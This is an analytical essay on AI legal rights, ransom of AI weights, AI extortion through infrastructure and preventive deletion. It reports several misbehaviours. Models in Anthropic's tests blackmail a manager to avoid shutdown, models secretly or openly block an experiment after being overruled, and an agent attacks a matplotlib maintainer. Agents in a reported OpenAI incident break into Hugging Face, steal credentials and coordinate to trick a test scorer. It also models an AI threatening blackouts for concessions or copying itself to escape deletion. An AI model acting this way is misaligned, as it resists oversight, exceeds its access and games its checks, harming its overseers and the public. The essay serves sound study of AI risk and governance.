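An AI with a bank account would resemble the victims of those quick kidnappings. Sardinian managers and entrepreneurs, whose wealth was often tied up in businesses, were held longer than freelancers. The grid AI could transfer millions in seconds, so an asset freeze would have to be automatic to make any difference, and it would also have to cover the assets of the AI's friends. In the earlier $50m ransom example, a freeze that cut the chance of payment from 50 to 20 percent would still leave the gang with an expected gain of $0.5m before any penalty.

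Kidnap insurance has the opposite effect, since it makes money available for ransom. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* presents a model in which insurance benefits cautious families as long as it doesn't raise the risk of kidnapping too much. An insurer that covered the grid AI would probably insist on good backups and locks, which might offset some of the added temptation for kidnappers.

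### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

A ransomware attack, in which malicious software locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, is probably the closest existing crime to seizing an AI's weights. The attackers are often abroad, the hostage is a file, and the victim may not get it back. According to *Ransomware Negotiation*, which cites the Sophos survey, ransomware hit 59 percent of organisations in 2024.

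North Carolina and Florida have banned public bodies from paying ransomware demands. StateScoop reports that North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including the courts, schools and the state university. Florida's ban leaves out educational institutions, and the state also gave its agencies and local governments 12 hours to report an attack. A sponsor of North Carolina's ban said people took notice after an attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company that paid a $4.4m ransom, according to Government Technology. The Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts with White House backing, agreed that payments "should be discouraged as far as possible" but couldn't agree on whether to prohibit them.

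A ban on ransom payments deters only gangs that choose their targets by who is likely to pay, and some gangs attack whatever they can break into. If the ban fails to deter them, the victim bears the whole loss. That may be tolerable when a town hall loses its parking records, but a government that lost its power grid in winter would be under heavy pressure to make an exception, and a gang that expected one would ignore the ban.

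Little good evidence exists on whether these bans reduce attacks, so the Italian experience is probably the better guide for now. It suggests that banning payment helps less than supporters hope, especially when others can pay on the victim's behalf.

### Digital minds as hostages

Philosophers and economists who have written about digital minds as hostages mostly worry about minds that can suffer, and therefore about threats to mistreat a copy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a machine that creates conscious simulations and threatens to mistreat them to blackmail someone outside the machine. Such a machine doesn't need to steal a copy of anyone to make this threat.

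Legal personhood for existing AI systems would do little to stop an extortionist who threatens to harm simulated minds, because no court that might enforce it could reach the extortionist. The extortionist has to convince people that the simulations exist and can feel, which may be impossible to prove. But someone who takes small chances seriously might feel obliged to pay even if they thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that a billion simulated victims were real.

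The economist Robin Hanson considers more ordinary crime in *The Age of Em* (2016), his forecast of an economy run by emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. Someone who stole an emulation could force it to work or to reveal secrets. Owners and emulations can spend heavily on security, but they have to stop every attempted theft. The labour of a stolen copy could also be worth more than any ransom. A thief who puts a copy of the grid AI to work for a rival supplier has no reason to demand a ransom.

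Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some digital minds might be capable of much greater wellbeing than humans, or have stronger moral claims. People could also copy them in very large numbers. If so, a thief with one file and a lot of computers could threaten more harm than any kidnapper in history, and the people most willing to pay a ransom would be those who took the argument most seriously.

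In later work, Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers store enough information about their most advanced systems to reconstruct them in future, so that later generations could make up for any mistreatment. The stored files would protect those systems against permanent loss, but a thief could also use them to hold a system hostage, and files that preserved a mind more faithfully would make it a more valuable hostage.

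### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of suffering on a very large scale, has proposed a way to reduce the harm done when someone carries out a threat. An AI would acquire an additional "surrogate goal" of preventing something that doesn't matter. His example is a platinum sphere of one exact diameter. The AI would object to such a sphere as strongly as to the thing it really wants to prevent.

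For the grid AI, that thing might be the torture of its copies. A gang that wanted the AI's money could then threaten to make a platinum sphere instead. The AI would be just as willing to pay, so the gang would lose nothing by switching, and it would gain if the sphere were cheaper to make than the copies were to run. If negotiations broke down, the gang would make the sphere and nobody would suffer.

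The proposal isn't meant to reduce the ransom. It works only if the AI gives in to the new threat as readily as it would have to the old one. If it were less willing to pay to prevent the sphere, the gang would go back to threatening the copies, and if it were more willing, the surrogate goal would attract extortion that might not otherwise have happened. The gang also has to believe the goal is genuine, which is hard to establish when the AI has an obvious motive to pretend. A threat that is cheaper to carry out is also more credible, as Alice's would be if the button cost her $5 instead of $500, so the AI might face more threats than before.

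People other than the AI might also pay a ransom. The engineer who would spend her savings to stop the torture of a copy doesn't care about platinum spheres, and nobody can reprogram her to. If a gang expects most of its money to come from people like her, it will keep threatening the copy, whatever goals the AI has.

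## Could an AI system with rights hold people to ransom through the infrastructure it runs?

An AI system that runs a power grid supplying heat and light to two million people could hold them to ransom without seizing anyone. It could demand something in return for keeping the supply on, such as money or a promise that nobody will replace it. Whether rights would strengthen its bargaining position depends on whether it refuses to work, threatens to stop unless people meet a demand, or sabotages the grid.

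### Refusal, threats and sabotage

Rights would make the most difference if an AI refused to work. If the AI running the grid is property, its owner can retrain it until it complies. A human employee can quit, and although American and English courts may award damages against someone who leaves before their contract ends, they almost never order anyone to keep working. International law also prohibits forced labour. An AI with human-equivalent rights could therefore lawfully stop work, and nobody could retrain it to make it resume. An AI with the legal status of a corporation would have less freedom, since many places forbid an electricity company to stop serving its customers without a regulator's approval.

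An AI system doesn't need rights to threaten to stop running infrastructure. The threat works because people can't quickly do without the AI, and losing the service would harm them just as much if the law classed the AI as equipment. Rights mainly affect whether the AI can keep what it gains by making the threat.

An American case from 1902, *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico*, shows how a court might treat a concession won under this kind of pressure. Fishermen who had sailed from San Francisco to Alaska under contract stopped work when they arrived and demanded much higher pay. The salmon season was short and the company couldn't find other crews in time, so its superintendent agreed. When the men came home, the company refused to pay the increase. A federal appeals court sided with the company because the men had offered nothing beyond the work they already owed.

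A court could cancel the grid AI's extra pay for the same reason, if it could reach the AI's account. An AI that foresaw this might ask for something a court can't undo, such as the publication of its weights.

Sabotaging a power grid takes access and skill, and no country gives anyone the right to do it. An AI that is legally property could do it as easily as one that can own money, if both had the same access and skill. Money might help an AI buy access it lacked, though it would also give the AI something to lose if a court convicted it.

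An off-switch would stop a saboteur from doing further damage, and Alexander and Simon argue that the law could require one even in an AI that was a natural person. But if the AI has already stopped working, switching it off doesn't bring the heating back, and the region needs something else that can run the grid.

### What the grid AI could demand

Suppose a blackout costs the region $20m a day. The authorities believe that the AI will stop if they refuse its demand and will keep working if they pay. They should be willing to pay no more than the loss they would avoid:

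maximum demand = daily loss × days until the AI can be replaced

The most the AI can demand is $60m if human operators can take over within three days, and $600m if they need thirty. Its abilities and legal status are the same in both cases.

The AI's legal status can lengthen the delay. Suppose the AI has a right to a ten-day hearing before anyone replaces it, and the region can't start preparing a replacement until the hearing ends. The blackout then lasts ten days longer, which adds $200m to its cost.

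| Time needed to replace the AI | No hearing, or a hearing after suspension | Ten-day hearing first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $60m | $260m |
| 30 days | $600m | $800m |

A hearing held after the authorities suspend the AI adds nothing to the ransom limit, because work on the replacement starts at once. A hearing held before the suspension would add less if the region could prepare the replacement during it. If the replacement took three days to prepare, the limit would be $200m instead of $260m. If it took thirty days, the hearing would add nothing, because it would finish long before the replacement was ready.

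The AI wouldn't necessarily get the maximum. A region that paid the whole sum at once might face a new demand the next day, so it would do better to pay daily and start building a replacement. The AI could still collect $600m over thirty days, but each payment would buy a day of electricity, and the most the AI could still demand would fall as the work progressed, to $200m after twenty days. The AI might therefore insist that the region stop work on the replacement. If the region agreed, it would be open to further demands for as long as it kept to the agreement.

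Assuming a constant daily loss is also optimistic in January. Pipes freeze and hospitals run short of generator fuel, so each day of a blackout does more damage than the last. If the loss were $20m on the first day and rose by $20m every day after that, three days would cost $120m and thirty days would cost $9.3bn. A fallback that took ten times as long would therefore multiply the limit by more than 75.

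The AI would also lose its fee if it stopped, and a court could take the few million dollars in its account, but both losses are small next to $600m. Salib and Goldstein suggest that when an AI breaks rules meant to keep it from gaining power, the penalty should reflect how useful the offence was to the AI, since the offence may not have done any harm yet. On that basis, a court could punish a threat that the AI never carried out. But the court couldn't collect more than the AI owned, so deterring an AI with little money would require the threat of suspension or the loss of its licence to operate.

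### How hard the system is to replace

Failures of ordinary software give some idea of the sums involved. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover, and its chief executive estimated the cost at $500m. The fault also hit Delta's main rivals, but they recovered sooner.

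In February 2024 criminals locked the systems of Change Healthcare, which processed payments for a large share of American pharmacies and hospitals, many of which had no ready alternative. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22m and later put the attack's total cost for the year at about $3bn. The ransom was less than 1 percent of that cost, which suggests that a real extortionist may get far less than the formula's maximum. Paying also did little to reduce the loss, since much of the cost came from rebuilding systems and supporting clinics that had gone unpaid.

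Neither incident involved an AI system that ran the service. It is unclear how many essential services already depend on AI that they couldn't quickly replace. A grid operator can manage, less efficiently, without an AI that only forecasts tomorrow's demand, but would find it harder to replace one that controls the supply minute by minute, especially if people stop practising that work.

The American air traffic controllers' strike of 1981 shows the value of people who can still do the job. President Reagan was able to dismiss more than 11,000 strikers because supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike kept many flights going. If engineers hadn't balanced the grid by hand for ten years, the region would have no such reserve.

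Another AI system could serve as the reserve, but copies of the same model would be a poor choice because they might stop for the same reasons. A system from another developer would be safer, provided it didn't depend on the same data centres.

### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI models would use a smaller form of leverage, a compromising secret. The Decoder reports that Anthropic placed 16 leading models from several companies in simulated businesses, where they handled email without supervision and could see sensitive information. In one scenario, the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

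According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier models blackmailed someone in up to 96 percent of runs, the rate for Opus 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about as often, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in about 80 percent of runs. None of these models had legal rights, and they found the secret they used for blackmail in emails that their work required them to read.

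The set-up made blackmail unusually attractive. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* reports that the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The AI company Scale ran similar tests, and its *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* points out that Anthropic's prompt ruled out alternatives such as appealing to the chief executive or other employees. Opus 4 recognised early versions of Scale's scenario as a test. After Scale made the emails more varied and the evidence subtler, the model's written reasoning no longer mentioned a test.

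The 96 percent figure shows that a model could recognise leverage and use it when it had no other way to avoid being shut down. The grid AI would be in much the same position if the law let its owner delete it and gave it no way to object. The figure doesn't measure how often a model would blackmail its owner in ordinary work.

In a 2025 follow-up study, Francesca Gomez ran the same blackmail scenario with ten models, but offered them an outside channel for raising concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell from about 39 percent of runs to about 1 percent.

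This is encouraging evidence for procedural protection, though the models had only the researchers' word that the channel worked. An AI that had seen a review board reject every previous appeal might trust such a channel less. The channel also didn't require legal personhood, because an owner could offer it to a system that was still property.

A guaranteed pause could be expensive on a power grid only if the AI stopped work in the meantime. The region could offer to delay the AI's replacement for ten days while a board heard its case, if the AI kept the power on. The delay would then cost whatever the region would have gained by switching to a better system ten days earlier, which is probably much less than $200m.

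### What later models did

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the blackmail came mainly from gaps in safety training. Claude 4's safety training examples were mostly conversations, and few showed a model acting on its own with software tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from internet text about how AIs behave, including science fiction.

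Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it, which reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and the AI only gave advice.

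Even a perfect score on the blackmail test can be misleading. After training on scenarios that resembled the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Running a grid is very different from handling an email account, so good results on the blackmail test are fairly weak evidence of what the grid AI would do.

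In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in different simulations. In one, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment because it might affect another AI's ability to withdraw consent. The project's leader had overruled the objection. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

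Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs.

These rates don't reliably show how the models compare. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct, and developed this one mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's output also included a remark that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs.

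These models were objecting to how the company would treat another AI, not trying to save themselves. If the grid AI likewise stopped the power supply on principle, perhaps to make the region close a coal plant, it might not care about a secure contract or a right to survive, and rights would do little to satisfy it.

At least one attempt at coercion has also occurred outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. When one of the program's maintainers rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. This was in effect a ransom demand. The agent had no legal rights and ran no infrastructure, but it could publish on the internet.

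### The Hugging Face incident

An AI system without rights can also reach infrastructure that nobody has put it in charge of, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks may have had no known solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck got onto the internet and looked for answers in other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, took passwords and other credentials, and gained administrator-level control of several groups of its servers. By 19 July they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

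METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

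No ransom demand has been reported. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

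The agents nonetheless had access that a ransomware gang would have valued. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself. Agents that did want a concession would have had several days to prepare their demand.

AI systems could also do damage by accident. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents used an internal OpenAI service for distributing software so heavily that it stopped working. An AI with more access than its owner realises could cause a blackout in the same way, and the authorities might mistake the accident for a threat.

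The incident is also relevant to strikes, because the agents could coordinate without anyone having organised them. When one asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, those whose reasoning OpenAI quotes chose to wait. Their coordination was unreliable, though, as others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So if the region's reserve system came from the same developer as the grid AI, it might join a strike it was supposed to end.

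An AI that legitimately runs a grid would already have much of the access these agents had to steal. Employers run background checks on human staff in such positions and monitor them. But *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that American government programmes for detecting dangerous insiders were set up when every insider was human. Some of their rules define an insider as "personnel", so the programmes may not cover an AI that does the same work as a human official.

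An AI with rights might be easier to fit into such programmes, because the law could make it register and answer to a regulator in its own name. It could also object to monitoring as an invasion of its privacy, as a human employee might.

### Limits on strikes in essential services

Societies already deal with workers who could endanger the public by stopping work. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, generally supports the right to strike. But its Committee on Freedom of Association accepts that a state may restrict or ban strikes in essential services, which it defines as those whose interruption would endanger people's lives, safety or health. The committee counts electricity, water supply, hospitals and air traffic control as essential, but generally not banking. It also recognises that other services can become essential if a strike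 lasts long enough.

A state that takes away workers' right to strike is supposed to give them access to quick, impartial conciliation and arbitration in return, with awards that bind both sides. Where a complete ban would go too far, the state can require a minimum service instead.

Under rules like these, the grid AI could have human-equivalent rights and still have no right to cause a blackout. It could take a dispute over its fee or its replacement to an arbitrator, whose decision would bind both the AI and the region. Like the review channel in Gomez's study, arbitration would give the AI another way to pursue its interests. An AI that runs a payment system would have more freedom to stop work, at least until people could no longer buy food or medicine.

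The comparison is weaker for resignation. A ban on strikes normally leaves each nurse or engineer free to resign, which rarely endangers the public because they seldom all resign together. If one AI runs the whole grid, its resignation has the same effect as a strike by the entire workforce. A law that let it resign only after training a successor would protect the region, provided the notice period was at least as long as the time needed to replace it. If a replacement could be ready in thirty days, thirty days' notice would remove all of the AI's lawful leverage.

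Enforcement is also different. A government can fine a union or dismiss strikers, and most strikers need another job and will live in the same country afterwards. The grid AI might not care about its reputation if it expected to be deleted when its contract ended. It would have more reason to obey the ban if good conduct earned it something it wanted, such as computing time after it retired.

### Threatening the supply of chips

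People could also try to gain leverage of their own. Salib and Goldstein look for ways to keep an attack on humanity against AIs' interests even as AIs grow more powerful. They argue that an off-switch could help even if it didn't work every time. In their conflict game, an AI gets 5000 if it attacks people who leave it alone and 3000 if both sides keep the peace. If an off-switch has an even chance of stopping the attack and leaving the AI with nothing, attacking is worth 2500 on average, so the AI does better by keeping the peace, as long as it expects people to do the same.

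Salib and Goldstein's more drastic suggestion is a system that could cripple worldwide production of the most advanced AI chips in an emergency. They compare it to a retreating army burning its own crops, which starves its own people as well as the enemy. But they expect the loss of advanced chips to hurt AIs much more than humans, because most ordinary computing runs on older kinds of hardware. If future chips made up half of what an AI could gain by conquest, the system would reduce that gain from 5000 to 2500, even if the attack were certain to succeed.

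Salib and Goldstein call these ideas "mere sketches" and say that they aren't military strategists. Such a system would have serious drawbacks.

A threat to wreck the world's chip factories would be almost useless against an ordinary ransom demand. If an AI running the power grid asked for $60m, no sensible government would carry out the threat, and the AI would know that. The threat is believable only when people expect to lose nearly everything anyway.

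Threatening to cripple chip production might also fail to deter an AI that already had enough computers, because existing chips would be left intact. And the harm to people might be much greater than Salib and Goldstein expect. Factories that make the most advanced AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. If AI systems ran power grids and hospitals, people would also need replacement chips to keep those services going, so carrying out the threat would harm people more as they came to depend on AI.

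A false alarm is another danger. Salib and Goldstein describe a "dead-hand" system, named after a Soviet system meant to allow nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. If the chip system worked automatically, a fault could set it off. With a 1 percent chance of a mistake each year, the chance of at least one in twenty years would be about 18 percent. If a human had to give the order, an AI could try to deceive or disable that person first. In July 2026 the people at OpenAI who dealt with the first signs of trouble didn't realise what their agents were doing, so it would be unwise to count on quick and accurate judgement in a worse emergency.

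The system would itself be infrastructure, and whoever controlled it could demand a ransom from everyone who needs advanced chips. A criminal gang might break into it, or a government might use it to make peaceful AIs work for nothing. To prevent this, several countries could each hold part of the authority to use it. But an AI planning an attack would then need to delay or deceive only one of them.

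## Who would have reason to destroy an AI system before or after it gains rights?

Besides kidnappers, the grid AI could be a target for an owner about to lose control of it, hostile states, competitors and people who think such systems shouldn't exist. Human-equivalent rights would make destroying it a more serious crime for all of them, but would also give some of them a new motive and a reason to act before the law took effect.

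### Why a weakening side may attack first

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) traces preventive attacks to a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Its weakening rival may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in a few years.

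Suppose people and AI systems share resources worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. People have a 75 percent chance of winning now but will have only a 25 percent chance from next year. Fighting now is worth 60 a year to people, or 600 over the decade. If they wait, the AIs might let them have everything in the first year. But from the second year the AIs could expect 60 a year from a war, so they would leave people at most 40 a year, which makes waiting worth at most 460 over the decade.

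Both sides would be better off if the AIs left people 65 every year. People would get 650 instead of 600, and the AIs would get 350 instead of the 200 they could expect from an immediate war. But after a year the AIs could do better by breaking the deal, and no court could stop them.

A slower change would be less dangerous. If people's chance of winning fell only to 70 percent by next year, they could get 100 by taking everything this year and expect another 504 from a war over the remaining nine years, for a total of 604. The AIs could then secure a year of peace by making concessions, which they can't do when the change is sudden.

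Salib and Goldstein call this situation a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at Athens's growing power. They see it as another reason to doubt that people would keep honouring an AI's protective rights as its abilities grew. They think private-law rights avoid the trap because trade makes both sides richer.

Whether trade removes people's reason to attack depends on how the two sides divide the gains. Suppose trade raises the yearly total to 200. If each side first receives what it could get by fighting and they split the rest equally, people get 80 a year even after the AIs have become stronger, which is more than the 60 they could get by attacking now. But if the AIs used their strength to keep all the gains, people would get only the 20 they could win by fighting at that point, so they would do better to attack now.

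### The period between announcement and enforcement

Salib and Goldstein's trap comes from an AI's growing abilities. A law with a start date can create a similar shift that is sudden but foreseeable. If a legislature votes in January to give the grid AI human-equivalent rights from the following January, its owner has a year in which deleting it is still lawful. A hostile state or a criminal gains much less from this delay, because breaking into a data centre is a crime both before and after the law takes effect.

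The delay also affects the AI's choice. Suppose fighting is worth 1000 to it and living under the new law is worth 3000, but it gets nothing if its owner deletes it first. It should wait peacefully only if it thinks the chance of early deletion is below two thirds. An announcement meant to reassure the AI could therefore prompt it to copy itself elsewhere, if it expected its owner to delete it before the year was up.

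Opponents would be in more of a hurry to destroy an AI system before it gained rights if they thought nobody could ever reverse the law. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that rights might create a "point of no return", and reply that people would probably override those rights if AI systems did something terrible. An opponent who believed this could wait, but the AI would have less reason to trust its rights.

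### When an owner would delete early

The owner is best placed to escape the law, by deleting the AI, but may gain little from it. If the grid AI becomes a natural person, nobody can own it, so the owner loses the AI's future earnings whether or not it survives. That gives the owner a reason to lobby against the law but not to delete the AI. Deletion helps only if the AI's survival would leave its former owner worse off. For example, the law might make the owner pay for the AI's computers, or the AI might take trade secrets to a competitor.

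The owner does better to delete the AI before the law takes effect if:

cost of deleting it < chance that the law will apply × cost of its survival

Suppose the law would make the owner spend $4m a year for ten years to keep the grid AI running, or $40m in all. Deleting it would cost $25m, because building a replacement would cost that much more than hiring the AI under the new law. If the law is certain to apply, the owner would save $15m by deleting the AI. The owner would probably wait until just before the law took effect, since the AI earns it money until then.

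The more a right would cost an AI's owner, the stronger the owner's motive to delete the AI before the right exists. A narrow right that only required the owner to store the weights might cost a few thousand dollars a year, and no sensible owner would spend $25m to avoid that.

Backdating the law could deter an owner from deleting a system before it gains rights. A legislature could announce that anyone who deletes a qualifying system after the announcement will owe a penalty once the law is in force.

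| The law | Cost of early deletion | Expected cost of keeping the AI | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to start in a year | $25m | $40m | Delete |
| Has an even chance of passing | $25m | $20m | Keep, for now |
| Certain, with a backdated $30m penalty that has a 60 percent chance of surviving in court | $43m | $40m | Keep |
| The same, but the penalty has a 40 percent chance of surviving in court | $37m | $40m | Delete |

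Courts may well refuse to enforce a retroactive penalty for deleting an AI. The US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were lawful at the time, though it leaves more room for backdated taxes and civil liabilities. The owner must also know about the penalty in advance, because a penalty the owner learns of only after deleting the AI can't prevent the deletion.

A law that took effect on the day it was announced would give owners no time to delete their AIs after the announcement. Owners who suspected the law was coming could still delete them beforehand, and the second row of the table shows when they would. At these costs, an owner who expected no further warning would delete the AI if they thought the law was more than 62.5 percent likely.

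An owner who wanted to avoid a law granting AI rights could delete the system, move its weights to a country without such a law, or retrain it so that it no longer met the legal criteria for personhood. The owner could also claim to have deleted the system but keep a secret copy, for which no one could enforce any legal protection.

### What landowners did about woodpeckers

American conservation law has prompted some early destruction of this kind. When North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners rushed to drain theirs. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) reports that within a few months they developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally would in a year.

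Lueck and Michael studied the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pine trees. Once the bird lives on a piece of land, the owner may not damage its habitat, but an owner of equally suitable land without woodpeckers may cut down the trees. Estimates of the timber income lost by protecting a single colony ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. Lueck and Michael reason that an owner should cut early if the chance of regulation, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of harvesting before the best time. The grid AI's owner faces the same kind of decision.

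To test this, Lueck and Michael used surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, made in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. Owners harvested 385 of the plots between the two surveys. Lueck and Michael counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot as a measure of how likely the birds were to move in. They also accounted for the trees' age, species and value, the productivity of the land and the type of owner.

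A plot of 50-year-old trees had a 44.1 percent chance of being harvested if there were no colonies within 15 miles. With 171 colonies nearby, the average for the area where the birds were most common, the chance was 50.9 percent. Moving from a low to a high density of colonies also lowered the age at harvest by 3.3 years. Lueck and Michael consider a few owners cutting much earlier a more plausible explanation than every owner cutting slightly earlier. If one owner in ten harvested at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

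The effect within 5 miles wasn't statistically significant. Lueck and Michael suggest that restrictions may already have stopped some of the owners closest to the birds from cutting. Proximity is also limited as evidence, because the woodpeckers were concentrated in one region, the Sandhills, where timber businesses may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (2004) gives some independent support, since it found that owners near the birds' habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear-cut it.

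The early cutting didn't last, though. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a draft paper by Lueck and Michael (2004), reports little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then, officials had roughly halved the acreage that owners had to protect for each colony. From 1995 they also offered to spare owners future restrictions if they protected the birds they already had. These changes may have reduced the incentive to cut, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

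The study shows that owners may destroy something early to avoid a law meant to protect it, but it can't show how many AI owners would do so. A landowner who cuts trees early still sells the timber, while someone who deletes an AI gets only some freed computer capacity. An AI, unlike a forest, might also find out what its owner is planning.

### Why a rival state might sabotage an AI

A state might attack another country's AI system whether or not the system had rights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They would have reason to do so whether the rival lost control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or kept control, which might let the rival neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons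 and dictate terms to them.

Rival states could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of a new model and escalate to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no government would dare to make an open bid for dominance, because every government knows its rivals could respond this way. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. As precedents for preventive action, they mention that Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

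The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument from Fearon's theory, treating commitment problems as a significant cause of war before one state develops superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also consider a second motive: a state might fight to secure the advantages of advanced AI for itself.

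Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat works only if governments can see what their rivals are building and can reach it. Security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign intelligence services. Governments can probably see and reach rival projects while training an advanced model takes many thousands of chips, but they might not be able to if developers learned to train one with far fewer.

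Nuclear weapons may also make an attack less necessary. In an essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear forces in a first strike. No attacker could rehearse such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. A country that can still retaliate has less reason to fear for its survival. In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies in effect that the decision depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may attack anyway.

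Mueller also points out that covert sabotage is hard to trace, which weakens the threat of retaliation and makes sabotage more tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends instead that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever its adversaries develop. If an attack would set a project back by only a week, a rival has little reason to risk a war by attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of preventive war.

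### Would personhood matter to a rival state?

A rival that fears an AI system cares about what the system can do and who controls it, so legal status alone would hardly change the rival's motive to destroy it. The rights that come with that status might strengthen or weaken the motive. If the AI could refuse military work, it would be less useful to its government and less threatening to foreign ones. But if its government also lost the power to shut it down, rivals would have more reason to fear it because nobody would control it.

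A hostile state that wants to black out a region would attack the AI that runs the local power grid only if that were easier than attacking substations or power lines, and only if engineers couldn't quickly take over. The AI's personhood doesn't affect either condition.

Rights might make an attack on an AI system riskier for the attacker. A government that recognises the AI as a person would have some duty to protect it, and voters might demand retaliation if it were destroyed. But the attacker's own courts wouldn't have to treat the destruction as a killing, and a secret attack may bring no retaliation.

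A government deciding whether to destroy an AI would probably give more weight to human casualties than to the AI's legal personhood. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to put AI data centres far from cities so that sabotage is less likely to escalate. That would be safer for people, but it would also reduce the political consequences of a strike on the AI. Personhood would offset this only if the public cared about the AI almost as much as about human neighbours.

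### Competing companies and AI systems

A competitor can already get rid of the grid AI lawfully by buying the company that owns it and shutting the system down. The economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in 2021 that about 5 to 7 percent of the drug industry acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer wanted to end a project that threatened its own products. If nobody could own or delete the AI, a competitor would no longer have this option.

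A competitor might want an AI gone even more after it gains rights. An AI that keeps its own earnings may reinvest them and stay in the market for decades, and no buyout can remove it. But a company that wiped the AI's weights would risk a lawsuit, and its directors would risk prison. Established companies have much to lose, so most would probably cut prices or lobby regulators instead. A competitor would be more dangerous if it were about to go bankrupt or operated from a country whose police wouldn't investigate.

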